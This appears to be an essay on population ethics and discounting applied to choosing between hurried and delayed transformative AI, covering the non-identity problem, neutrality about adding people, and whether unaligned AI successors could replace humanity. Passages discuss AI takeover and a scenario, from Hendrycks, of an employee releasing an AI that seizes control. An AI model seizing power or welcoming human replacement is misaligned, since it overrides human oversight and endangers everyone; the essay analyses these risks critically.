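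Melinda Roberts argues that the usual reasoning contains a mistake about probability. Looking back, we say that a woman born thirty years after governments choose Hurry exists because of that choice and almost certainly would not have existed under Wait. But just before the choice, her chance of existing under Hurry was also tiny, because it depended on a long series of unpredictable accidents. If that chance was one in a trillion under either policy, her expected well-being was 50 trillionths under Hurry and 80 trillionths under Wait, so Hurry was worse for her.

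But the chances are equal only if the populations are the same size. With 10 billion people under Hurry and 6 billion under Wait, any particular person is about two-thirds more likely to exist under Hurry. Her expected well-being is then 83 trillionths under Hurry and 80 trillionths under Wait, which makes Hurry better for her. Counting only total well-being gives the same ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Roberts's argument does not cover cases like Clare's, where the child could not have existed without the disease. A defender can say only that such choices are less clearly wrong.

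Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, bases a person's complaint about being created on parts of her life instead of the whole. On his view, some reasons can make an act obligatory, and others can only make it permissible. The suffering in a possible person's life is a reason of the first kind not to create her, while her happiness can only make creating her permissible. For example, Amy's life would contain 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. Amy could object to the six months, but her happiness can still make creating her permissible. Not creating her would also be permissible, because then there would be no Amy to complain.

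How this applies to Hurry and Wait depends on why the people under Hurry are at 50. Suppose each of them has 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, while each person under Wait would have 81 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. The extra suffering under Hurry is a reason to choose Wait, and since people under Wait would also be happier, the happiness in the lives under Hurry does not seem enough to justify choosing it. Now suppose each person under Hurry has 51 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. They are still at 50, but they suffer no more than people would under Wait, so Pummer's distinction gives governments no duty to choose Wait for the sake of later generations. Anyone who thinks the gap between 50 and 80 matters in itself will find this too weak. This limitation could matter a great deal if the main drawback of a hurried transition is that later people miss out on happiness.

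### Rights for people who are expected to exist

Most defenders of future people's rights say those people will have rights once they exist. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that future people already have some rights.

Floris imagines a generation that could use its resources to limit climate change but spends them on trivial benefits for itself. The damage would harm people living two thousand years later, but a century after the choice, another generation solves the problem, so nobody in the distant future suffers. Floris thinks the first generation still wronged those distant people, because it ignored their claims when it made its choice. If their rights could be violated only once they existed, then either the first generation wronged nobody when it acted, or whether it wronged anyone depended on later luck.

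Floris attributes rights to "expected persons", meaning people who are sufficiently likely to exist. He compares them to the dead. Just as we can carry out a dead woman's wishes for her sake, although she no longer exists, we can restrict our own actions for the sake of people who do not exist yet.

Floris does not claim to fully solve the non-identity problem, but he adopts a reply from the philosopher Rahul Kumar. On this view, we need to know what kind of being a person will be in order to owe her something, but we don't need to know which individual she will be. If we owe the people of 2150 a fair hearing, we owe it to whoever they turn out to be. The people at 50 could therefore complain that the governments that chose Hurry had ignored them. They would have a weaker complaint, or none, if those governments had taken their claims seriously and chosen Hurry for good reasons.

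Parfit had already objected to a similar argument. We can say that Hurry is worse for "the people of 2150", but only if the phrase refers to different people under different policies. He compares this to praising a general for always ending up on the winning side, which shows skill if he wins his battles but not if he changes sides whenever he is about to lose. Floris can answer that expected persons have a complaint if others ignored their claims, even if they are no worse off. But Clare's case is still a problem for him, since she might think carefully about her child's claims and still act wrongly by refusing to wait.

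Floris also argues that expected persons have weaker rights than living people. He says that if one thing is valuable only for the sake of another, it is less valuable than the other. For example, the opportunity to educate a neglected community matters because educating people matters. Likewise, being an expected person matters only because being a person does. Living people therefore have a higher moral status now, although each expected person will have the same status once she exists.

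The strength of a right also depends on what is at stake. Expected persons' interest in avoiding disaster can outweigh trivial benefits to us. But if the resources needed to protect them would otherwise feed living people who can't get enough to eat, and the two groups' interests are equally weighty, Floris gives priority to the living. He concludes that his view is compatible with moderate but not strong longtermism.

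Therefore, if Hurry would save a living patient and Wait would save one future person from a delayed disaster, the patient comes first. Floris does not say how many future deaths would outweigh one present death, and governments would need to know this to choose between the policies.

It is also doubtful that future people's rights are weaker. If the bomb buried under a school in the earlier example will explode in twenty years, there will almost certainly be pupils in the building. Their claim not to be blown up seems as strong as that of pupils there today. Uncertainty about whether anyone will be there could justify giving the claim less weight, but Floris's argument would make it weaker even without that uncertainty.

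### When AI makes future people less likely to exist

Existential risk makes it uncertain whether there will be any people in 2150 to hold these rights. How this affects Floris's view depends on whose existence the probability refers to. Any particular individual has almost no chance of existing, so nobody would pass a test applied to individuals. It makes more sense to apply the test to the probability that anyone will be alive in 2150. If nothing else threatens humanity, that probability is 95% under Wait and 90% under Hurry.

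Floris leaves open whether moral status rises with the probability of existing or is the same for everyone above some threshold. Both versions have a problem when the choice itself changes that probability. The table adds a reckless policy with a 60% risk of extinction, and gives a weight of 100 to the rights of future people who are certain to exist.

| Policy | Chance that there are people in 2150 | Weight of their rights if it rises with probability | Weight of their rights with a 50% threshold |
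|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 95% | 95 | 100 |
| Hurry | 90% | 90 | 100 |
| Reckless | 40% | 40 | 0 |

Although the difference between Hurry and Wait is small, on either version governments owe the least to future people under the policy that endangers them most. On the version with a threshold, governments could escape their duties altogether by making human survival unlikely enough. That can't be right, just as a man can't reduce his debt by endangering his creditor's life.

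One solution would be to use the probability before the choice is made. But that probability depends partly on what the governments are likely to do. If they are 80% likely to choose the reckless policy and otherwise choose Wait, the chance that there will be people in 2150 is 51%, just above the threshold. If they are 90% likely to choose the reckless policy, the chance falls to 45.5% and future people have no rights against them, so the governments would owe less because they were more likely to behave badly.

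A better solution is to use the highest probability that the governments could bring about, which is 95%. No policy could then weaken the rights that count against it. Dangers that the governments could not prevent, such as an AI project in a country they have no influence over, would still lower this probability. The change fits the aim of Floris's view, since he wants rights to limit what people do at the time they choose.

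Even with this amendment, it isn't clear that expected persons have a right that Hurry violates. The rights Floris describes, such as rights to a sustainable environment and enough resources, concern the conditions people will live in. In the original example, those conditions are equally good under both policies. Extinction would leave nobody living in bad conditions.

If humanity died out, the expected persons of 2150 would never exist. Floris could say that reckless governments had wronged them anyway, because on his view a wrong does not depend on how events turn out. But the complaint would then belong to people who never exist at any time, and Pummer rejects such complaints as "ghostly". The comparison with the dead does not help, because the dead once existed and had wishes of their own. To object to extinction on behalf of expected persons, Floris would need to argue that they have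 a right to come into existence, or show that their never existing is a loss in some other way.

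## Is it a wrong if future people never exist?

AI could damage the future by making later generations' lives worse or by preventing those generations from existing. People living under a permanent tyranny could complain of it, but extinction would leave no later generations to complain. How much governments should fear extinction compared with a bad future depends partly on whether a good life that never happens is a loss.

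### Miserable lives and happy lives

Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to suffer terribly throughout a short life. Far fewer think it is wrong for a couple who could have a happy child to choose not to. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. On this view, there is a reason not to create miserable lives but no matching reason to create happy ones. One way to defend the asymmetry is to distinguish, as Pummer does, between reasons that require an act and reasons that only permit it.

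In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) describes Nikita, who makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. The simpler view that possible people's well-being never counts has the unwelcome implication that Nikita acts wrongly.

The asymmetry makes a large difference to AI policy. Suppose one policy carries a 5% risk of extinction, and another carries a 1% risk of a world where 10 billion people have a well-being of −20, on a scale where lives below 0 are not worth living. Otherwise, both policies lead to 10 billion people at 80. This example leaves aside the deaths of living people for now. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, the extinction risk is an expected loss of 5% of 80, or 4 points per person. The risk of misery is an expected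 loss of 1% of the drop from 80 to −20, or 1 point, so extinction is the greater worry. If missing happy lives do not count, the extinction risk adds no expected loss, and the risk of misery becomes the greater worry, at 1% of 20, or 0.2 points.

Taken strictly, the asymmetry also seems to recommend extinction. Every realistic future includes some miserable people. If happy lives count for nothing, no number of them can make up for one miserable life, so humanity should stop having children. Thornley calls views with this result "very hard". On "hard" views, happy lives can make up for miserable ones created alongside them, but not for any harm to existing people. On "soft" views, happy lives can also justify some harm to existing people, though they never make it obligatory. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry and wants humanity to continue needs a hard or soft view.

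### Is adding people neutral?

Behind the second half of the asymmetry lies the intuition that adding a happy person to the world is neutral. The philosopher John Broome (2005) defines this precisely: a world with an extra person is neither better nor worse than the same world without her. Broome thinks the intuition breaks down, and Harvard University's *John Broome, “Weighing Lives”* sets out his argument using three worlds. Here they are with numbers added:

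| World | Ruth | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | 40 |
| C | 78 | 70 |

If adding Leo is neutral, B is neither better nor worse than A. C is better than B, because Leo gains 30 and Ruth loses only 2. But C seems worse than A, because Leo's existence is neutral and Ruth has lost 2. If C is better than B but worse than A, then B must be worse than A, which contradicts the assumption that adding Leo is neutral.

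One possible reply is that C is neither better nor worse than A. Leo's existence then cancels out Ruth's loss, even though it was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out harms to other people. Extinction kills living people and prevents future people from existing. If the absence of future people can cancel out those deaths, extinction may be no worse than survival, even though many people adopt the neutral view out of concern for the living.

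*Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) replies that the intuition is defensible if we interpret it correctly. A defender might compare A and C to careers in music and law. Neither career is better, and a slightly higher salary for the lawyer doesn't make law the better one. On this reading, we should expect greediness when two things are hard to compare. This removes the contradiction, but the defender still has to explain why billions of deaths, unlike the slightly higher salary, are a large enough difference to settle the comparison.

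### Thornley's dilemmas

Thornley has two further arguments, which apply to any view on which, other things being equal, we may create happy people but need not. The first comes from *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), and begins with a choice between creating Amy with a well-being of 1 and creating Bobby with a well-being of 100. On "narrow" views, either choice is permissible. On "wide" views, we must create Bobby. Thornley then gives the narrow views a third option:

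| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | never exists |
| 2 | never exists | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

If option 1 is still permissible, we are allowed to leave Amy at 1 when we could have raised her to 10 merely by creating someone else with a good life. If option 3 is permissible, we are allowed to reduce Bobby from 100 to 10 to create Amy with a mediocre life, which even the total view forbids. If only option 2 is permissible, then adding option 3, which is itself wrong, has made option 1 wrong too. Thornley compares this to a story in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then switches to blueberry when he learns that there is also cherry.

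Wide views avoid this problem but run into trouble when choices are made in sequence. Suppose that pulling one lever creates Amy at welfare level 1, and later pulling a second lever prevents Bobby from existing at welfare level 100. Taken separately, each pull is permissible, because nobody has to create a happy person. But if someone ties the levers together, so we must pull both or neither, the choice is between Amy and Bobby again and pulling both is wrong. It is odd that tying the levers together should make this difference. In politics, a government could avoid wrongdoing by splitting one decision into two votes.

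A defender of a wide view can say that pulling both levers is always wrong. But then whether someone may decline to have a happy child depends on whether she had a less happy one decades ago. Past choices do sometimes matter, as when we have made a promise, but Thornley asks for whose sake we would now have to create Bobby. It can't be for Amy's sake, since her life will be the same either way. If it is for Bobby's sake, or for nobody's, the reason seems to apply equally even if Amy had never been born.

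The second argument imagines that surgeons can split Anna's brain and put each half in a copy of her body. Without the split, her life is worth 80. With it, her life before the split is worth 70, and the lives of the two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, are worth 100 each. If Lefty and Righty count as extra people, many person-affecting views count the split as a harm to Anna, although she seems to get everything that matters in survival twice over. If they are not extra, their well-being counts in full. But then we could be obliged to keep splitting people until there were vast numbers of lives barely worth living, which is much like the repugnant conclusion that person-affecting views were supposed to avoid. Humans cannot currently be split this way, but a conscious AI could presumably copy itself whenever it had the hardware.

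Defenders of neutrality can object that rejecting it might require large sacrifices from living people. In another of Thornley's examples, humanity would go on to have 100 million billion wonderful lives if it survived. On the total view, all 8 billion living people should accept lives barely worth living to raise the chance of that future by about 8 in 100 million (8 billion divided by 100 million billion). But Thornley also describes a case in which future generations will exist only if one person scratches her finger, and living people will have wonderful lives either way. On hard views she must not scratch it, because that would harm her and benefit nobody who already exists.

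It is much easier to believe that she should scratch her finger than that everyone should give up nearly everything for a tiny chance. So happy lives that never exist plausibly count for something, even if they count for less than the total view implies.

### Reasons to prevent extinction that do not count missing lives

Extinction would kill everyone alive, which is a powerful reason to prevent it even for someone who gives no weight to people who will never exist. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on controlling future AI systems, put the risk of extinction over the next decade at more than 10%. With more than 8 billion people alive, that amounts to over 800 million deaths in expectation. We owe each of these people a duty not to expose them to such a risk without their consent, and few duties are stronger.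 Whether the medical benefits of earlier AI could outweigh that duty depends on living people's own interests.

The deaths are not the only reason to prevent extinction, however. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. If only the deaths mattered, the larger war would be worse only by the deaths of the last 1% of humanity. The deaths also give no reason to prevent an extinction that kills nobody, such as one in which people stop having children.

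The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that we have a reason to care whether future people exist, because much of what we value now depends on our confidence that others will live after us. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine living to a normal old age, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Readers' own lives aren't cut short in either case, yet Scheffler thinks many people would lose heart. A cancer researcher would see little point in work that might take fifty years to produce a treatment, and even work without distant goals, such as writing history, might seem less worthwhile.

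If Scheffler is right, extinction is bad for living people even when it comes after their deaths, because it defeats their projects. This supports a duty to one another not to destroy what gives our lives meaning. The duty seems strong enough to justify considerable sacrifices, though it is less clear that it could require anyone to die. It also weakens the further off extinction is, since hardly anyone loses heart on learning that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Scheffler's argument therefore supports ensuring that humanity has successors for a long time, but not making the future as long or as populous as possible.

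Transformative AI could also remove some of this dependence. If AI cured cancer within ten years, the researcher's project would no longer depend on people living in 2100. Other projects, such as keeping a language or religion alive, would still need people to continue them. Janna Thompson (2017) treats the desire to pass on a heritage as one source of obligations to successors, along with parents' concern for their children and the ties between citizens of a political community that lasts for generations.

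Anca Gheaus, in *The Right to Parent and Duties Concerning Future Generations*, starts from adults' interest in raising children. Children alive today will have this interest when they grow up, and they can raise children well only if the world can support another generation. We therefore owe them such a world. Their children will have the same interest, so the duty extends to distant generations. Gheaus accepts that if nobody started life as a child or brought one up, a generation that used up all the world's resources and ended human life would breach no obligation of justice. On this account, reckless extinction wrongs people who wanted to be parents, but nobody would have that complaint if everyone freely decided not to have children.

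Charlotte Unruh, in *On our special relationship with future generations*, argues that future people differ from strangers in a distant galaxy because we bring them into existence. Parents who cause a vulnerable child to exist have a responsibility to protect it. In the same way, Unruh thinks, living people must ensure that the people they bring into the world have a decent standard of living. Each generation has this duty, so ideally the burden on any one of them is small. But if surveillance technology could make a dystopia permanent, later generations may never get the chance to fulfill it, and most of the burden falls on us.

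This supports a strong duty not to leave later generations in misery or under tyranny. It gives much less support to a duty to prevent extinction, because Unruh's duty is conditional. If we bring people into existence, we must secure them a decent life. A generation could satisfy this duty by having no children, just as someone can avoid breaking a promise by never making one. In practice, people will keep having children, and some 1.3 billion will be born before transformative AI arrives under Hurry. Their parents' generation will have brought them into a world where they face a 10% risk of being killed at age ten or younger, and Unruh's duty plausibly forbids that.

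### Could AI successors take our place?

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody comes after us if humans go extinct. That would be true if an asteroid killed everyone, but an AI that did so might go on to build its own civilisation. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) considers such AIs from three moral perspectives and argues that only one, which gives special importance to preserving the human species, clearly favours a long delay to make AI safer.

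The usual argument for delay is that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, while a delay would only postpone that value by a few years, so even a small reduction in risk is worth a long wait. On the total view, however, value does not depend on species. If AIs would be capable of well-being and would flourish across the galaxy for millions of years, most of the future's value might survive human extinction. The deaths of living people would still be terrible, but those people might also gain from faster medical progress, so their interests may favour haste if the risk is low. Every generation dies and is replaced by another anyway, so on this argument, someone who still insists on delay for the sake of the far future is motivated by attachment to humanity as a category.

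Hurry and Wait show how much the argument needs. Let a future in which humanity survives be worth 100, and let the AI civilisation that follows human extinction be worth r times as much. Leaving aside living people's deaths and the cost of ten years' delay, the expected values are:

Hurry: 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 100r = 90 + 10r

Wait: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 100r = 95 + 5r

The Wait option is ahead by 5(1 − r) points, where r is the value of the AI civilisation relative to ours. The lead is 5 points if that civilisation is worthless and 2.5 if it is half as valuable as ours. The lead disappears only if the AI civilisation is about as good as ours, on average, across everything we think might happen.

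Defenders of the argument say we know too little to assume an AI civilisation would be worse than ours, but that does not mean r averages 1. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the AIs are not conscious and their civilisation is worthless, a 10% chance that it is as bad as ours would be good, and a 50% chance that it is just as good. The average is then −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, and Wait is ahead by 3 points. For the average to reach 1, the good AI civilisations would have to be 2.2 times as valuable as ours. That is possible if AIs are far happier or more numerous than we are, but a surviving humanity could create happy AIs too.

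There are also reasons to expect a civilisation of AIs that had seized power to be worse than one that people had planned. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an online discussion among effective altruists, one participant points out that a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals, which need not include anyone's well-being, even its own. Another answers that a misaligned AI could still be good at making itself happy. A critic of Barnett's post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that the kind of beings who exist may matter much more than their number, and that other humans who reflect carefully are more likely to reach values he would share. Barnett's side can reply that real AIs learn from human writing and so will not have random values.

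Someone can also reject the total view and appeal to what living people want. Most people strongly want humanity to continue, whereas AIs that do not exist yet have no wishes we could disappoint. Similarly, a couple who have a baby do not wrong the robot they could have bought instead. This reply works well on a narrow person-affecting view. It is weaker on a wide view, because both futures contain someone, and the choice between them looks like Thornley's choice between Amy and Bobby. If the AIs would be happier than the humans, a wide view gives us some reason to prefer them.

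### Hendrycks's warning

In *Suicidal Compassion*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) agrees that utilitarianism can recommend replacing humans with AIs, and regards this as a reason to keep utilitarians from steering AI development. He cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior. Critch estimates that another 5% welcome replacement because they think AIs will be fitter to survive.

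Many utilitarians at AI companies may hope for a compromise in which AIs have most of the universe and humans keep a small share. Hendrycks does not claim that they want people to die, but he worries that nobody can control the outcome that precisely. Suppose voters decide to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. A utilitarian employee who thinks this will prevent an enormous amount of future happiness might be tempted to release an AI that could take control, and accept some risk of extinction.

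As an alternative, Hendrycks recommends Eigenism, the theory that we should care about others' well-being in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. It allows a parent to put her child before a stranger, and humanity to put itself before AIs while still giving them some consideration. In the online discussion of his essay, one critic objects that people also tend to feel more connected to their own sex, race or nation. The critic also says the theory's founding paper gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Another complains that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its implications, and says slave owners could have done the same.

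These are serious objections to Eigenism, but Hendrycks has a better argument that does not depend on Eigenism. A few employees have no right to gamble with everyone's lives based on a moral theory that most people reject, even if the theory is true. Critch's percentages are one researcher's estimates, so they are weak evidence of how likely such a gamble is. The objection to the gamble would be just as strong if only one person could take it.

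### What turns on consciousness

On the most common version of the total view, only conscious beings have well-being. On another version, preferences are enough, and an AI that wanted things might count even if it felt nothing. If consciousness is what matters, the badness of an AI takeover depends heavily on what the AIs are like:

| The AIs that replace humanity | On the total view | On a person-affecting view with the asymmetry |
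|---|---|---|
| are not conscious | about as bad as an asteroid that kills everyone | bad because living people die |
| are conscious and have good lives | perhaps no worse in the long run than human survival | bad because living people die |
| are conscious and have miserable lives | worse than the asteroid | bad because living people die and because the AIs suffer |

Conscious AIs could also count as future generations in Unruh's sense, since people would have created them much more deliberately than they create their own distant descendants. On Scheffler's argument, AIs could be our successors only if they cared about some of the things we care about. An AI civilisation would continue some of our projects if it kept our music and finished our science, but not if it covered the planet in factories for no purpose we could recognise. Neither kind of civilisation would satisfy the would-be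 parents in Gheaus's argument.

If AIs can suffer, the people who create them may do wrong long before any takeover. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company, OpenMind, that creates a conscious AI called Emma for its own purposes. Aligning Emma involves harming her over what amounts to many millennia of thinking, and the company may have to create and destroy many unaligned versions of her. OpenMind can foresee this harm and plans to inflict it, whereas parents usually have a child in order to love it and can't foresee most of the harm it will suffer. The first half of the asymmetry counts heavily against creating Emma, and on that half alone her later happiness could not make up for the harm. More time spent on safety work could therefore protect humans and still wrong the AIs, if the work consisted of painful training on conscious systems.

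## Discounting for time and for growth

Suppose humanity survives and people are living by the sea in 2150. A government deciding whether to build them a sea wall has to compare a cost today with a benefit more than a century away. Economists do this with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. Over a century, small differences in the rate have a large effect. With continuous compounding, $1 million of benefit in 100 years is worth about $370,000 today at a rate of 1% and about $7,000 at 5%.

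One reason to discount the wall's benefit is that it comes later, and another is that the people who receive it will probably be richer than we are. Transformative AI has little bearing on whether the delay itself matters, but it could make the difference in wealth enormous.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists combine the two reasons in a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who worked on the theory of saving in the 1920s. The formula compares the value of giving one extra unit of consumption to a typical person living t years from now with the value of giving it to a typical person today.

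The rate of pure time preference, δ (delta), is the yearly rate at which the weight we give to welfare falls merely because it comes later. A gain t years from now has a weight of e^(−δt), where e is about 2.718. If δ is zero, the date of a gain does not affect its weight.

If consumption per person grows at rate g, someone living t years from now will consume e^(gt) times as much as we do. An extra meal does less good for someone who already eats well, and η (eta) measures how quickly the good done by extra consumption falls as people get richer. Someone who consumes twice as much gains half as much from an extra unit if η = 1, and a quarter as much if η = 2. An extra unit in t years therefore does e^(−ηgt) times as much good as it would today.

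Multiplying the two weights gives e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so the extra unit loses value at an annual rate of

r = δ + ηg.

For example, if δ is 1%, η is 1.5 and growth is 2%, the discount rate r is 4%, of which one percentage point comes from lateness and three come from growing wealth. The full rate applies to consumption, but only δ applies to welfare, so someone who sets δ at zero can discount a rich descendant's extra income without caring any less about her welfare.

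### Does welfare matter less because it comes later?

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of imagination.

Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit made the point more vividly in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). In their example, someone who has just turned twenty-one learns that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert one evening. At a pure time preference of 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's day outweighs about 485 million deaths 2,000 years later. Cowen and Parfit add that most of the usual reasons for discounting are about something other than time. Later benefits are often less certain, for instance, but then we should discount them for their uncertainty, and a benefit that is certain should keep its full value however distant it is.

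People prefer to have good things sooner, and this impatience may affect how soon living people want AI for their own sake, but it is no reason to care less about anyone else. Someone who borrows for a holiday repays the loan herself, whereas a generation that discounts its descendants' welfare makes other people bear the consequences.

The essay *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* suggests that a person-affecting view might justify a positive δ. This is a poor justification because, although such a view may give no weight to people who never exist, it gives no reason to weight someone who will exist in 2200 less than someone who will exist in 2100.

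A better defence of a positive δ appeals to partiality. Parents may favour their own children over strangers, so perhaps a generation may favour its children over its remote descendants. Mogensen asks in a 2022 article whether this is the only ethical argument for a positive δ. He thinks it works best for decisions that concern the global community as a whole, such as climate policy.

But partiality does not support a constant rate. Our concern may fall steeply between our children and our great-grandchildren, but a descendant thirty generations away is hardly more of a stranger than one twenty generations away. A constant δ of 1% would keep halving a descendant's weight every 69 years. Cowen and Parfit point out that partiality is a better reason for giving our own people more benefits than for discounting harms to others. A government may spend more on its own citizens' hospitals than on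 foreign ones, but it may not move its nuclear tests abroad because foreigners' deaths count for less. A reckless AI project looks more like the nuclear tests, since it puts others at risk of harm. And if transformative AI arrives in fifteen years, the youngest people it affects will be our own children, whom partiality gives us reason to favour.

The other main defence of pure time preference is that without it, people would be morally required to save too much. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in the 1990s. Suppose investments always return 5% and η is 1.5. Under the best plan, people save until the discount rate equals the return, so with δ = 0 consumption must grow at 5/1.5, or 3.3% a year. Capital must grow just as fast, so every generation has to save two-thirds of its income (3.3/5). Raising δ to 2% cuts the growth rate to 2% and the share saved to 40%.

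Saving two-thirds is an absurd demand, but raising δ, the rate of pure time preference, is a strange way to avoid it. Cowen and Parfit say that nobody has to make such large sacrifices, and we can agree without treating later people's pain as less important. Pure time preference would also weaken duties that are easy to meet, such as not burying a bomb under a future school. We could instead choose a higher η, which gives more weight to the fact that savers are poorer than their heirs. With δ = 0 and η = 4, the share saved falls to 25%.

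### What experts recommend and governments use

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed more than 200 economists for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The most common answer for δ was zero and the median was 0.5%, though a minority with high figures raised the mean to 1.1%. The median recommendation for the overall discount rate was 2%. More than three-quarters of the economists were comfortable with that rate, and over 90% accepted something between 1% and 3%. Many of the recommendations did not follow from the Ramsey rule, and economists who agreed on the overall rate still disagreed considerably about its components.

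Nesje, Drupp and colleagues reported philosophers' answers to similar questions in a 2023 article. The philosophers' median was also 2%, but they had different reasons for it. This is some support for 2% as a working rate in ordinary times, but much weaker support if transformative AI may arrive soon, because the economists in the 2018 survey expected long-run growth of under 2% a year and answered years before the release of ChatGPT.

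Government rates vary more. The US Office of Management and Budget adopted a default rate of 2% in 2023. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to return to its 2003 guidance, which uses 3% and 7%. At those three rates, a $1 million benefit a century from now is worth about $135,000, $50,000 and $900 today.

In 2003, the UK Treasury set a discount rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project, falling in steps to 1% for benefits more than 300 years away. The 3.5% consists of 0.5 percentage points for pure time preference, 1 for the risk of catastrophe, and 2 for growth. For risks to health and life, the Treasury leaves out the growth term and starts at 1.5%.

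### What a boom does and does not discount

Growth of 10% a year for 30 years would make people about 20 times richer than we are. With η = 1, an extra unit of consumption would do them a twentieth as much good as it does us, and with η = 2, a four-hundredth. If we were sure of such a boom, saving to leave them more money would take from poorer people to give to richer ones.

The discount for growth does not apply to deaths. A woman killed at 30 in a richer future loses as many years as a woman killed at 30 today, and her years may well be better. The same result holds in money terms. People 20 times richer would probably pay about 20 times as much to avoid a given risk of dying. With η = 1, each of their dollars does a twentieth as much good, so the two effects cancel and only δ is left. The UK Treasury uses a lower discount rate for health for this reason.

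Discounting for wealth also applies to some things that growth cannot produce more of. Suppose people today would each pay $100 a year to keep an ancient forest, and their descendants, 20 times richer, would each pay $2,000. Discounting the $2,000 for wealth brings it back to $100. If growth destroyed most other forests, the descendants would pay more than $2,000, and the forest would be worth more to them than to us even after discounting. But if AI gave them substitutes they liked just as well, it would be worth less.

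Freedom is harder to value in money, because people living under a permanent tyranny might be rich and still unable to use their money to escape. Their wealth is no reason to discount their loss of freedom. So if Hurry leads to a rich tyranny, the growth term gives governments a reason not to worry about the subjects' incomes, but it doesn't justify neglecting their rights.

Growth can also be high on average while some people get none of it. Suppose a boom makes 90% of people 20 times richer and leaves the rest as they are now. An extra unit of consumption for a randomly chosen person then does 0.9/20 + 0.1 = 0.145 times as much good as it does today, almost three times the figure for a boom that everyone shares. For benefits that go specifically to the excluded tenth, the growth term is zero.

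### Averaging over worlds that grow at different speeds

All of this assumes that we know how fast the economy will grow. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of 1% growth, a 40% chance of an AI boom with 10% growth, and a 10% chance of no growth. Let δ = 0 and η = 1, so that the discount rate in each case equals the growth rate. The average rate is then

0.5 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.1 × 0% = 4.5%.

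It is tempting to discount everything at 4.5%, but this is a mistake. What we need to average is the value of a future dollar in each case:

| Growth | Probability | Value today of $1 in 10 years | Value today of $1 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | $0.905 | $0.368 |
| 10% | 0.4 | $0.368 | $0.00005 |
| 0% | 0.1 | $1 | $1 |
| Weighted average | | $0.700 | $0.284 |
| Effective annual rate | | 3.6% | 1.3% |

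The boom still contributes to the average over ten years. But a dollar received a century from now in the boom is worth almost nothing today, so nearly all the value comes from the other two cases and the effective rate falls to 1.3%. At that rate, a sea wall that provides $1 million of benefit in 100 years is worth $284,000 today, compared with $11,000 at 4.5%.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that when we are unsure which discount rate is correct, the effective rate falls for benefits further in the future until it reaches the lowest rate we consider possible. A 40% chance of an AI boom therefore cannot reduce the value of a distant benefit by much more than 40%, however large the boom.

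In 2004, Christian Gollier pointed out that an equally reasonable-looking method gives the opposite answer. It calculates how much a fund would hold after 100 years at the same uncertain rates, rather than what the wall's benefit is worth today. One dollar grows to $2.72 at 1% and about $22,000 at 10%, and stays at $1 at 0%. The average is about $8,800, which corresponds to an annual rate of 9.1%. The boom now accounts for nearly all of the average, whereas before it had almost no effect. By this method, the effective rate rises with the time horizon, towards the highest rate we consider possible, and the wall looks worthless compared with the fund.

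The error is to treat a dollar in a boom as equal to a dollar in a stagnant world. A dollar put into the fund grows to $22,000 only if people become 22,000 times richer, and each of those dollars then does a 22,000th as much good as a dollar today. A dollar put into the fund therefore does one dollar's worth of good in every case, and a fund of $284,000 does as much good as the wall. The wall is the better gift if it costs less than $284,000. Gollier and Weitzman agreed in a joint 2010 paper that the two methods give the same answer once we account for how much good a dollar does in each case, and that the effective discount rate falls as we look further into the future.

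The effective rate falls only because the uncertainty is lasting. If each year's growth rate were drawn at random from the same three, good and bad years would balance out and the effective rate would stay at about 4.4%. Uncertainty about AI is mostly lasting. We do not know whether transformative AI is near, and the answer will affect growth for decades.

The longer the period, the more the value of a future dollar depends on the slowest-growth case. Over 500 years, the 10% chance of no growth accounts for 97% of that value, and replacing it with a 10% chance of slow decline would make the effective discount rate negative. Nobody can estimate such chances well. This uncertainty matters more for nuclear waste than for a sea wall, and it matters least for policies that pay off within a few decades.

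### Why a boom or a catastrophe should raise interest rates

The Ramsey rule also describes how real people save, if δ is set to their actual impatience. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years, or dead, has little reason to save for that time. If many people expect either, savings become scarce and borrowers have to pay more for them, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) rises.

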